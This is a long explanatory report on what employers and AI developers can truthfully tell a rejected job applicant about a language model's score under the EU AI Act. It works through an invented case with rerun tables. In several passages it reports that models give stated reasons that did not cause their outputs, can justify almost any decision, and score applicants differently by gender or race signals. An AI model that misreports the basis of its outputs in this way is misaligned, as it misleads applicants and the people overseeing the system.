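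The last method is to change one detail of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs, without examining the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues used it to establish the correct answers for their test of the three tools. In one investigation, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", leaving the arithmetic unchanged, the error occurred in 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors.

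The employer, or the specialist company on its behalf, could do the same for Ana. It would need the same version of the model with the same instructions and settings, and it would run each version of her application many times, because a model can give different scores to identical text. In this invented example, single scores typically vary by about 5 points around their average:

| Version of Ana's application | Average of 30 runs | Runs scoring 74 or more |
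|---|---|---|
| As she submitted it | 61 | 0 |
| Gap filled with two more years in her last job | 75 | 19 |
| Gap kept, two years added to an earlier job | 63 | 1 |
| Foreign degree replaced with a comparable local one | 73 | 14 |
| Gap filled and degree replaced | 77 | 23 |
| Sentence about a hobby added | 62 | 0 |

With this much variation, a difference of less than about 3 points between two averages could be chance. The hobby makes no detectable difference. Filling the gap raises the score a lot, but it also gives Ana two more years of experience, which might explain the increase. The third row shows that the extra experience alone adds only 2 points, so the gap itself seems to matter.

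The hobby sentence is a control, included because any change to a text can affect a model's output. The most reliable result in Rastogi's experiment was that an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when added to the profile the model had criticised than when added to another. An investigator who made a single relevant edit without a control could mistake this kind of effect for the reason for the output.

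Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each full investigation, in which an AI agent chose and ran 5 to 15 edits, so investigating all 950 rejections would cost about $950 to $1,900. The agent might choose poor edits, and Karvonen and colleagues think many of its written explanations are partly wrong or miss important causes. They trust the measured effects of the edits but not the agent's explanations of them.

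Running the case again has other limits:

- It covers only the changes that somebody tries. If the layout of Ana's CV lowered her score and nobody altered the layout, the table would not show it.
- Small effects disappear in a single case. Thirty runs can reveal a penalty of 14 points for a career gap, but not a difference of 1 point for a woman's name. Arcuschin and colleagues needed 2,500 loan applications to establish that one model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.
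- The result may not hold if other details change. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan and advises to save another $10,000. She does so, but by then she is 34, and with a complex model the advice may no longer be valid. They prove that an altered case reveals nothing reliable about a model's behaviour if the result does not also hold for similar cases.
- Some outputs have no reason that anyone could put into words. Karvonen and colleagues excluded behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason after minor rewording, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna. Part of the difference between two applicants' scores may be of this sort.

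The third limit affects advice about the future more than explanations of the past. The application Ana sent scored 75 without the gap, whether or not the same change would help her next time. The employer could check whether the gap explains her score by trying gaps of one and three years and a few different ways of writing the dates. If the score changed erratically, the gap would be a poor explanation.

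### What each source can certify about one decision

| Source | What it can certify about Ana's 61 | What it cannot certify |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated reasons | Which reasons the software gave, and whether they match the facts in her CV | That those reasons produced the score, or that the list is complete |
| Attribution scores | How one method divides the score, compared with a stated starting point | What would have happened if one detail had been different, unless somebody checks the combinations |
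| Reading the model's internals | At most, that the model represented a concept such as gender while it processed her application | That the concept lowered her score |
| Running the case again | Whether a particular change raises or lowers the average score from the same version of the model | The effect of changes nobody tried, very small effects, or how the model arrived at the number |

Rerunning the case with altered details is the only one of these methods that tests a cause directly without access to the model's weights, so employers should use it to check the others. The model's stated reasons are an easy source of ideas about what to alter. If the model's explanation attributes Ana's low score to her project experience, the employer can add a project and see whether the score changes. If it does not, the reason was probably wrong, and the employer should not repeat it to her.

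Even a careful set of runs explains the scores the model tends to give, not the one it gave on the day. This hardly matters for Ana, because none of her 30 unchanged runs reached the cut-off. It matters more for an applicant who scored 73 on the day but averages 74. The most accurate explanation of that rejection is that the software ran once, and the applicant might well have reached the shortlist on another run.

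## What must the model's developer tell the companies that build on it?

To rerun Ana's application, her employer would need the version of the model that scored her. The developer controls that version and may have replaced it since. The Act gives the employer no direct right to information from the developer, so the employer has to rely on the specialist company for information about the model.

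| From | To | What the Act requires | Applies to recruitment software from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Specialist company | Documentation of the model (Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII) | August 2025 |
| Model developer and specialist company | Each other | A written agreement on information, access and assistance (Article 25(4)) | December 2027 |
| Specialist company | Employer | Instructions for use (Article 13(3)) | December 2027 |
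| Employer | Ana | Notice that it uses the system on her (Article 26(11)) and, on request, an explanation (Article 86) | December 2027 for the notice; disputed for the explanation |

### The documentation every developer owes

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a developer must provide documentation to companies that *intend* to build its model into their systems, so the specialist company can ask for it before choosing a model. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

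The documentation must contain at least the items in Annex XII. It must also give the company a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable it to meet its own obligations under the Act.

*Annex XII*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, lists the tasks the model is intended for, the kinds of system it can go into, the developer's acceptable use policies and the release date. Other items include the model's architecture, its input and output formats, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include error rates or test results. The specialist company needs much of the listed information to connect its software to the model, but little of it would help a recruiter recognise a bad score.

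Under Article 53(1)(a), the developer must record its evaluation results, but it has to share them only with national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and only on request. Punzi and colleagues note that the same restriction covers the detailed specification of the model, the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. They think this information would help downstream providers comply. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, also lists the computing resources used for training and the model's energy consumption, which would not help Ana.

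The wording suggests that the second test requires more than the list in Annex XII, because the list is only a minimum and the documentation must pass both tests. If the specialist company cannot describe the model's limitations without the developer's evaluation results, it has a fair claim to them. But the duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets, and the company would be making this argument to a supplier it depends on. Until December 2027, the developer can also reply that the company has no high-risk obligations yet.

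### The Model Documentation Form

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with Article 53. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Signatories commit to keep documentation up to date and give relevant information to downstream providers and the AI Office. The chapter's Model Documentation Form combines the items from the two annexes and marks who should receive each one, so the specialist company gets only part of the completed form.

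Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Code largely leaves the information gaps in place. This may be slightly harsh, because signatories also commit to answering requests for further information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. However, that commitment is subject to confidentiality, and the developer will usually be the first to judge what is necessary. In recital 41 of the Omnibus, the European Union says that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

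### The written agreement

From December 2027, Article 25(4) will give the specialist company a stronger basis for asking. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component of it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs "to fully comply" with the Act. Because this particular recruitment system needs to comply, the agreement should cover what a general description of the model leaves out.

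The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide. The old list covered AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, and a developer might have argued that a model was none of these. During the talks, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, from the news service MLex, reported that the negotiators wanted to extend the duties to developers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable.

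The Omnibus therefore also added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the list in Article 99(4), which allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Both parties have a duty to make an agreement, so an authority could also fine the specialist company for not having one, even if the developer had refused to negotiate. Ideally, authorities would take account of who refused.

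An agreement can also contain very little, because Article 25(4) does not list the necessary information and a large developer can offer a small customer non-negotiable standard terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but according to Punzi and colleagues it had not yet done so. They mention other templates, including clauses drafted with the Commission's support for public bodies that buy AI.

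The protection of trade secrets is unclear. On the European Commission's *Article 25* page, paragraph 5 protects them in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. A specialist company could therefore argue that secrecy does not justify leaving something out of the agreement. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, since paragraph 3 concerns product manufacturers and has little to do with disclosure. Recital 88 of the Act also expects suppliers to help without compromising their trade secrets.

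### Known failure modes and technical access

The Omnibus's most specific disclosure duty is in Article 25(2), which applies when a company becomes the provider of a system that somebody else first put on the market, for example by changing its purpose. The original provider already had to cooperate and give the new one the necessary information and reasonable technical access. The amended text specifies that, where relevant, this includes:

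- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

This duty does not cover Ana's case. The specialist company built its own system on a *model* and has been the provider of that system from the start, so nobody's role changed. The company would have to obtain the same information through the written agreement. The list in Article 25(2) may still help the company negotiate, because it shows what the legislators thought a new provider needs to know.

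The duty also has an exception that makes it much less useful for general chatbots. It does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The Act contained this exception from the beginning, but the Omnibus made explicit that it frees the provider from cooperating as well as from handing over documents. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, an employer that screens CVs with a general chatbot would get no help from Article 25(2), because either the chatbot was already high-risk or its provider had excluded that use.

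The duty should matter more for narrower products. Suppose a company sells a program for drafting job advertisements and says nothing about high-risk uses. If a customer adapts the program to rank applicants, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the seller would have to tell the customer about known failures.

### What developers' terms of use do

Whether a developer has ruled out high-risk use depends on its terms and marketing. In late 2025, the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restricted automated decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, mainly by requiring human review or supervision. None appears to have banned recruitment software outright. Developers revise these policies often, so the specialist company would need to check the current version, which Annex XII entitles it to see.

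A condition requiring a person to review decisions about jobs probably does not trigger the release in Article 25(2), because it implies that customers may use the product for such decisions. It could still affect Ana's employer, since rejecting 950 applicants in one batch might breach the terms under which the specialist company obtained the model.

A complete ban would be harder to assess, because Article 25(4) has no equivalent release. A developer that had banned recruitment uses could hardly owe assistance to a customer that hid such a use from it. But if the developer knew what the specialist company was selling and kept supplying the model, the ban would be a poor reason to refuse an agreement.

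### Open models

Article 53(2) exempts developers of models released under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duties if the weights, the architecture and information on usage are public. This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components from the written agreement, but expressly not general-purpose models. The original text already excluded models, but the exclusion matters more now that Article 25(4) covers them by name.

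A developer could therefore owe the specialist company a written agreement but no Annex XII documentation. The agreement requirement seems hard to apply to a model that thousands of companies download without contacting its developer. The licence might count as the agreement if it contained the necessary information, or the developer might argue that it does not "supply" a company that only downloads a file. Neither the Act nor the Omnibus settles this.

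The specialist company would gain a lot from an open model in other ways. It could keep the same version for as long as it liked, rerun Ana's application years later and study the model's internal calculations.

### A recruitment system tested against the rules

Punzi and colleagues examined the gaps with software developers and compliance staff from the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. After agreeing on terminology and on the recruitment design described earlier, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, into a checklist of 94 items with 488 guiding questions. They then compared the information a downstream provider needs with what the Act and the Code entitle it to receive.

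Several questions are hard to answer without the developer's help. One is whether the provider can see the whole calculation of the score, including the parts handled by another company's components. Another is how the provider keeps changes to a hosted model from making its results inconsistent. The most demanding is whether the information meant to make the system interpretable accurately reflects the process behind the output, and how the provider checked this. No company could honestly say that the paragraph of reasons about Ana accurately reflects that process.

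The paper also gives examples of evidence that providers could collect. With a closed model, they can rerun applications with altered details. With an open model, they can also analyse which features the model relies on and document intermediate steps in the scoring. Punzi and colleagues list some evidence only for open models, but a provider could partly collect it for closed ones too. For instance, the specialist company could compare a closed model's scores before and after an update if it knew about the update and could still use the old version.

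The study examines legal requirements, so it offers limited evidence about what developers withhold in practice. It does not name the model's developer, list requests that a developer refused, or report how many of the 488 questions the bank could answer. The items it identifies as unavailable are those the Act reserves for authorities, chiefly the detailed specification, the training methods and the reasons for design choices. A developer might share some of these voluntarily, and might also withhold information that the Act requires it to share.

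The toolkit also shows a gap that better documentation would not close. The bank's system involves no further training, so Punzi and colleagues apply the data-quality rules in Article 10 of the Act only to the testing data. On this reading, Article 10 requires nobody to check whether the model's training data could disadvantage women or people with career gaps. A regulator might disagree, because somebody did train the model, but the specialist company could hardly examine data it has never seen.

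### From the specialist company to the employer

Under Article 13(3), the specialist company must put what it knows into the instructions for use. It can learn much of the required content, such as the software's accuracy, from its own tests.

The instructions must also describe changes that the provider planned in advance and any maintenance the system needs, including software updates. This is the information for which the specialist company depends most on the developer. If the developer can replace the model without notice, the accuracy figures may be wrong by the time the employer reads them. The employer will probably never learn of a limitation that the specialist company omits, because the employer receives the instructions and not the developer's documentation.

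### What a contract can and cannot fix

| What the specialist company needs to know | Who knows it | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model scored Ana, and when it will change | The developer | A version number for every score, advance notice of changes, and continued access to old versions |
| Results of the developer's own tests for bias and errors | The developer, if it ran such tests | A duty to share the results, under confidentiality if necessary |
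| Whether the model's internal representation of gender affects its scores | Nobody until someone runs the test, which requires the weights | Access to the weights, or a test that the developer runs on request |
| How often the software underrates people with career gaps | Nobody until someone tests it | The specialist company's own tests, for which it needs no secrets |
| Every factor that produced Ana's 61 | Nobody | Nothing at present |

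The clause on old versions would be easy to write and especially useful to Ana. Her employer must keep its logs for at least six months. If the developer withdraws the model after three months, the employer will still have a record of her score but no way to find out whether her career gap lowered it. The specialist company should therefore ask for access to each version for at least as long as its customers keep their logs. The developer may object to the cost of running old models, but it could limit access to occasional reruns.

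A developer can also help without giving away its secrets. Karvonen and Marks needed a model's weights to test whether its representation of race or gender changed its interview decisions. The developer could run a similar test on applications sent by the specialist company and report only how the scores changed.

Contracts help much less where the developer lacks the information too. Even the stronger wording of Article 25(2) covers only known limitations and failure modes, and it does not require the original provider to look for others. A developer that never tested its model on CVs has nothing to disclose about CVs, which gives developers a slight incentive not to test. The specialist company can test the model on CVs itself, and the Act already requires it to test its own system. But the developer does not have a complete explanation of Ana's score, so no contract clause can oblige it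 to provide one.

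## What can a deployer truthfully tell the person affected?

Ana's employer owes her an answer even though nobody can fully explain her score. How much it can truthfully tell her depends largely on how much of the decision the software leaves to the model. Suppose the specialist company sells three versions of its recruitment system:

- With published rules, the model only extracts facts from each CV, and an ordinary program turns the facts into a score using rules that the employer has published.
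- With direct scoring, the model gives the score itself, as in Ana's case so far.
- With a recruiter's decision, the model gives a score, but a recruiter reads every file and decides with the score on her screen.

Ana scores 61 in each version, and the replies below are invented. A sentence is verifiable if the employer can check it against a record, a calculation or a test that the employer can repeat.

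### When published rules set the score

Suppose the job advertisement explains the scoring. Applicants get 20 points for a relevant degree, 4 for each year of relevant experience (up to 40 points), 15 for having led a project, 15 for a project management certificate and 10 for a second working language.

| Sentence in the reply | Can the employer verify it? |
|---|---|
| "Our software found these facts in your CV: a relevant degree, four years of relevant experience, one project led, two working languages and no project management certificate." | Yes, against the CV, and so can Ana |
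| "Under the published rules, these earn 20, 16, 15, 10 and 0 points, which makes 61." | Yes, by adding them up |
| "Our recruiter read only the 50 applications with the highest scores, and the lowest of these was 74. Nobody read yours." | Yes, from the logs |
| "With the certificate, you would have scored 76, and she would have read your application." | Yes, by applying the rules again |

This reply satisfies the narrow reading, because it gives the software's role and the grounds for the rejection. It also nearly satisfies the wide reading, which requires reasons for the score itself. Nobody needs to know how the model found the degree in Ana's CV, since she can see whether it got the facts right. If the software missed her certificate on the third page, she can point this out and the employer can correct the score. She can also object to the rules, for instance because points for each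 year of experience disadvantage people who have cared for children.

The weak point is the word "relevant". Ana has worked for six years, but the model counted only four because it classed the other two as the wrong kind of job. The employer can't check that classification by looking at dates. It could have a person confirm each one, or restrict the rules to things that need no judgement, such as dates and certificates. But an employer might reasonably think that these cruder rules would select worse candidates. In Ana's case the classification made no difference, because six years would have brought her only to 69.

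### When a true reason is bad advice

Ana is most likely to act on the sentence about the certificate, and a deployer can easily get it wrong. Under a points system, she can make up for a weakness in one area with a strength in another. In many other decisions, failing a single condition rules a person out. If the employer also excluded everyone without a driving licence, and Ana had none, the sentence would be correct about her score, but the certificate would not get her application read.

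Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this problem in explanations of refused requests. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States, where the rules exclude families with net assets above $100,000 and families that own a home suitable for them to live in. The family fails both conditions. Arunkumar gave the rules and the application to Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, which explained that the family's assets were too high. The explanation is true and cites the correct regulation. But if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be refused again because of the home.

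Arunkumar calls the missing quality "recourse validity". An explanation has it if the person could reverse the decision by changing only the facts it cites, while still asking for the same thing. Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, leaving aside what the person is asking for, and let C be the cited facts that the person may change. Then

the explanation is recourse-valid exactly when C shares at least one fact with every Rᵢ.

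In the housing case, R₁ contains only the assets and R₂ only the home. An explanation that cites only the assets misses R₂, so it fails. If all the reasons shared a fact, citing any one of them in full would be enough.

The study covers seven sets of rules. Three determine who can get food assistance, public housing or student aid in the United States, and four control access to computer systems. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several reasons, there was no single true reason that would have been enough in 95% to 100% of cases. Arunkumar then scored 141,750 explanations written by 20 language models. For refusals with several reasons, the share of recourse-valid explanations varied a lot between models:

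| Models | Recourse-valid explanations |
|---|---|
| 11 smaller open models | 23% to 70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44% to 97% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92% to 99% |

Giving a true reason was often not enough to show the person how to reverse a refusal. Of 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% cited too little, so the person would still have been refused after fixing everything mentioned. The leading models did much better, but still averaged only 84% when there were four or more independent reasons.

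Checking the letters for accuracy would not have caught this. Arunkumar had three language models judge explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings hardly distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, one judge distinguished them almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect), but another reached only 0.67. An employer that uses a model to check its letters should therefore ask it whether acting on the explanation would work, and first test it on cases with known answers.

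Some remedies take little effort. Telling the model to name every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking three small models what the person should change did not help, but giving them a complete list of reasons, calculated from the rules, raised their average to 95%. An employer with published rules can do this easily, since a program can work out the reasons and the model only has to phrase them. The employer should still check the final wording. When Arunkumar applied the specific changes that these models had recommended without such a list to the requests, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval.

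The study's main limit for Ana is that explicit rules made all the decisions. A program could calculate every reason for a refusal, so Arunkumar knew the right answer in each case. With direct scoring, no such list of reasons exists. In the closest test, the model had to explain a decision without seeing the rules. The share of recourse-valid explanations from Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, fell from 97% to 58%, and for public housing from 100% to 15%. This suggests that models give poor advice about decisions whose basis they cannot see, but the test measures whether the advice would work, not whether the stated reasons caused the decision. The cases are also artificial combinations of facts, so the percentages do not show how often real applicants get bad advice.

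### When the model gives the score

With direct scoring, the employer could write much the same letter, but one of its sentences would be unsafe.

| Sentence in the reply | Can the employer verify it? |
|---|---|
| "Our software sent your application and the job description to a language model, which returned a score of 61 out of 100." | Yes, from the logs |
| "Our recruiter read only the 50 applications with the highest scores, and the lowest of these was 74. Nobody read yours." | Yes, from the logs |
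| "You scored 61 because you have limited project experience." | No. The model wrote this, and it may not have affected the score |
| "We ran your application through the same version of the model 30 more times, and it averaged 61. Without the two-year gap in your CV, it averaged 75." | Yes, if the employer can still use that version |
| "We do not know everything that affected your score." | Yes, because nobody does |

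The employer is most likely to go wrong with the sentence about project experience. The experiments on faithfulness described earlier show that a model's stated reasons often leave out what changed its answer, so by including the sentence the employer would be presenting a guess as the reason for its decision. The sentence is tempting because the software has already produced a well-written paragraph that says this, Ana's CV probably does contain something that fits, and most recipients would find it more satisfying than an admission of ignorance. Asking a second model to draft the letter from the CV and the score would be worse, because that model had no part in the scoring.

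The employer can tell Ana about the paragraph. It could write, "The software also produced a comment about limited project experience. We have not been able to confirm that this affected your score." The employer can verify both statements, and Ana can still check whether the comment fairly describes her CV.

On the narrow reading, the employer could send just the first two sentences of the table. Ana would learn that software had scored her and that nobody read her application, but not that the gap in her CV lowered her score by about 14 points. On the wide reading, the employer would have to include something like the result of the reruns, which is still a partial answer. If the law required every factor behind the score, no employer using direct scoring could comply.

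The reruns' result about the gap could lead to a discrimination claim. An employer that accepts the narrow reading therefore has a good commercial reason not to do the reruns, and can then truthfully tell her that it does not know why she scored 61.

### Explanation Cards

Ana could still read too much into a tested reason. She might conclude that a career gap always lowers a score by 14 points, or that her next application to this employer will also fail. The Explanation Cards proposed by Günther and colleagues are meant to prevent such mistakes by stating what a reader may conclude.

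Their sample card is for someone whose loan application a small model has refused. The model comes from an old German dataset, so the amounts are in Deutschmarks. The card first gives the reason, which is that the applicant has no savings, and recommends opening a savings account with 100 marks. It then gives the limits of this advice:

- It holds as long as the savings are above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account.
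- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- A change of job, or in the number of people who depend on the applicant financially, could alter the result.
- Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, get the same refusal and the same advice.

A card for Ana might say that the gap lowered her score whether it lasted one, two or three years, and however she wrote the dates. It would add that nobody had tested other vacancies or later versions of the model. It should also make clear that she can use this information to challenge the decision but not to improve her next application, since she cannot undo the gap. Reasons that applicants cannot change may be common. In the three benefit programmes that Arunkumar studied, between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons could not be reversed without changing something the applicant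 had no control over, such as citizenship.

A card for Ana's software would be less reliable than the sample. Günther and colleagues used a decision tree, a model made of simple yes-or-no splits, so they could work out exactly where its answer changes. With a language model, the employer can only report the variations it has tried. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards on users, so it is unclear whether a card would help a rejected applicant or only give them more to read.

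They suggest that providers could supply cards to deployers under Article 13, and deployers could use the cards to write their Article 86 explanations. This seems a sensible division of work, because the specialist company could build the reruns into its software once, whereas each employer would otherwise have to design its own tests.

### When a recruiter decides with the score in view

Now suppose the vacancy attracts few enough applicants for the recruiter to read every file. She sees Ana's score, reads her CV and rejects her, much as she did with Marek.

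| Sentence in the reply | Can the employer verify it? |
|---|---|
| "Our software gave your application 61 out of 100 and showed the recruiter this score with a paragraph of comments." | Yes, from the logs |
| "The recruiter opened your file on 3 September and decided the same day." | Yes, but the logs do not show how carefully she read it |
| "The job requires experience of managing a budget, and your CV does not mention any." | Yes, against the advertisement and the CV |
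| "This is why she did not invite you." | Only partly. A note from the time would support it |
| "The score did not influence her." | No |

This reply works best on the narrow reading, because the employer can state its own grounds. On the wide reading, the employer would also have to explain why the model gave Ana 61 and wrote those comments, which raises all the difficulties of direct scoring again. A court might be less demanding here, since a person weighed the case.

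The recruiter may be mistaken about why she rejected Ana. She may have glanced at the score of 61, skimmed the CV and made the decision within a minute. When Ana asks for an explanation three weeks later, the recruiter opens the file again, looks for a reason and notices that the CV shows no budget experience. By then she may sincerely believe that this was her reason. A reason she wrote down when she made the decision is therefore much better evidence than anything she writes afterwards, although it may only repeat the software's comment.

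The employer can easily test her explanation by looking at the people she did invite. If several of them also lack budget experience, the reason is doubtful, and the employer should ask her again before it writes to Ana. Whatever she says, the employer should remove the sentence claiming that the score had no influence. It could replace that sentence with a count, such as "Of the 12 people she invited, three had scored lower than you."

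### Are good grounds enough?

Some lawyers would say that searching for the true cause is a mistake. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that people need a justification of a decision more than a technical explanation of how the system reached it. He calls a system that can support such justifications "justifiable AI". His example is consumer credit, where he thinks Article 86 does not apply because the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers a right to an explanation. But his argument for justification would apply equally to recruitment.

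The argument rests on a distinction in the philosophy of science between how somebody arrives at a conclusion (the "context of discovery") and the reasons that support it (the "context of justification"). Intuition, mood or bias may influence a judge, but the written judgment has to set out facts, law and a chain of argument. Nobody expects a record of the judge's brain activity, and Górski thinks many technical methods for explaining AI offer the equivalent of such a record. He also cites research in which lawyers did not know how to interpret these methods' results, such as a text with the most influential passages highlighted.

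Górski thinks it is not enough for a deployer to name the AI system it used. Under Polish law, a court may consult an expert but is not bound by the expert's opinion, and a court that follows the opinion cannot justify its judgment just by saying that an expert has decided. Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a credit score. The bank should set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them, in a form the customer can act on. He calls this a broad interpretation of the right to an explanation, but it differs from the wide reading because it requires good reasons for the decision and not mainly the causes of the score.

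By this standard, the reply based on published rules does well, and so does the recruiter's if the budget requirement is sensible. The reply for direct scoring, "You scored 61 and the cut-off was 74", does badly because it is the kind of answer Górski rejects. The employer cannot fix this with a better letter, because nobody at the company had any reason for rejecting Ana beyond the score. Somebody would have to read her application now and decide whether to invite her, and the letter should describe this as a new decision. If that person concluded that Ana should have been invited, the employer would have no justification left for the rejection.

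Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the results of technical methods, with a layer of logical rules to keep the text accurate. He acknowledges that the models may invent things. A more basic problem is that a model can write a justification for almost any decision, as Veldanda's tests showed.

#### Discrimination behind good grounds

The main objection is that a decision can be discriminatory even when the reason given for it is a good one. Suppose the recruiter rejects 20 women because they have no budget experience, and invites 10 men who have none either. Each woman's letter is true and the requirement is reasonable, but the recruiter discriminates by applying it only to women, and no single letter would show that. Models can do the same, as Karvonen and Marks found by changing only the signals of race or gender in résumés.

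Górski acknowledges that apparently neutral data can stand in for race or gender. He points out that the Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to relevant financial information, which removes some of these substitutes. A similar rule would not help in the example, because budget experience is clearly relevant to the job.

A better reply is that explaining Ana's score would often not reveal discrimination either, because small effects cannot be seen in a single case. On this view, applicants should get justifications, while providers and authorities test the system for bias. Górski's paper partly supports this division, since he considers technical methods useful to engineers looking for errors and biases. But not every effect is small, and if only the engineers received the result about Ana's gap, she would never learn of it.

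Another reply is that a duty to give grounds exposes decisions that have none. Górski mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which automated risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families and the authorities relied on the results without further insight into them. Officials who had to justify each case from the facts might have noticed that they could not. This is an advantage of his approach, although officials under pressure might still have found a plausible ground for each family.

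The comparison with judges is weaker than it looks. Courts don't ask for a judge's mental processes partly because there is no way to get them. The employer can give a model the same case 30 times with one fact changed and no memory of the earlier runs, which nobody can do with a judge. Where a quick test could show that a career gap decided the outcome, good grounds for the decision are not a sufficient reason to leave the result out of the reply. The best reply to Ana would contain both the grounds for the decision and the results of a few reruns with changes to details that matter in discrimination law.

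### The Austrian manuals

Employers can draw on two practical guides, one for businesses and one for consumers, from the project for Austria's social affairs ministry that also produced the report by Hospes and colleagues. Both guides predate the Omnibus and give August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86, a date that is now in doubt.

The business guide, Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), contains a template reply. The employer fills in what the system did, how much it influenced the decision (high, medium or low), which data it processed, what it produced, how the criteria were weighted and what the decision means for the person. A second template explains why Article 86 does not apply, when that is the case. If a request does not specify which law it relies on, the guide recommends answering under both Article 86 and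 the GDPR.

With published rules, the employer could complete every line of the model reply in a few minutes. With direct scoring, it could not truthfully complete the line "The key influencing criteria were weighted as follows", because it does not know the weights. It may be tempted to copy in whatever criteria the software listed. The guide says that a complete explanation of a complex model is probably impossible, and advises companies to focus on what the person can use. But the model reply has no sentence saying "we do not know", so an employer using direct scoring should add one, followed by the results of any reruns.

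The section on human review needs a similar change. Its standard sentence says that a named person or department reviewed the system's output, which would be false in Ana's case. The template only recommends this section, although elsewhere the business guide says that companies must report how far people took part in the decision. An employer could therefore leave the section out and believe it had followed the template, even though the most useful fact for Ana is that nobody read her application.

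The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's consumer guide of the same title (2025) includes a template request that Ana could use to ask how the system contributed to the decision, what the main reasons were, how the employer weighted the criteria and why, and whether a person reviewed the result and how. The guide advises her to describe how the decision affects her, enclose proof of identity, and claim under the GDPR at the same time if personal data is involved. She could also ask what facts or comments the software recorded about her, which version of the model scored her, and whether anyone has rerun her application with details changed. She should send the request soon, while the employer still has its logs and the developer still offers that version of the model.

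## Can people catch the errors of a system whose reasoning they cannot follow?

Under Article 14, an overseer could correct Ana's score before the employer rejects her. In experiments, people catch some of a system's errors. But when the system is usually right, they can easily do more harm by reversing its correct outputs than they prevent. Explanations have mostly made reviewers more willing to accept the system's outputs, and have improved accuracy only slightly at best.

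According to Kaya and Bogers (2026), few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions in hiring. The experiments described here used simulated advice or older models, so they don't show how well a recruiter would oversee the most capable models of 2026.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as Ana's recruiter formally does.

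On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An organisation that cared only about the measured result would therefore have done better, on average, to use whichever of the two performed better alone.

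The outcome depended heavily on which of them was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
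| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. If so, oversight works best where it is least needed, and a recruiter can improve a weak system's decisions but will tend to make a strong system's decisions worse.

These results are partly out of date, because the experiments ended before most people had worked with large language models. The results also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Nobody has shown that general-purpose models choose staff better than recruiters do, so it is unclear which row of the table Ana's case resembles.

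### Recruiters with a discriminatory adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research body, ran an experiment much closer to Ana's case, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained statistical models on the results to predict who would do well.

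In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant and a plus or minus for each characteristic, so participants could see that being a woman had lowered someone's grade. The researchers also told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

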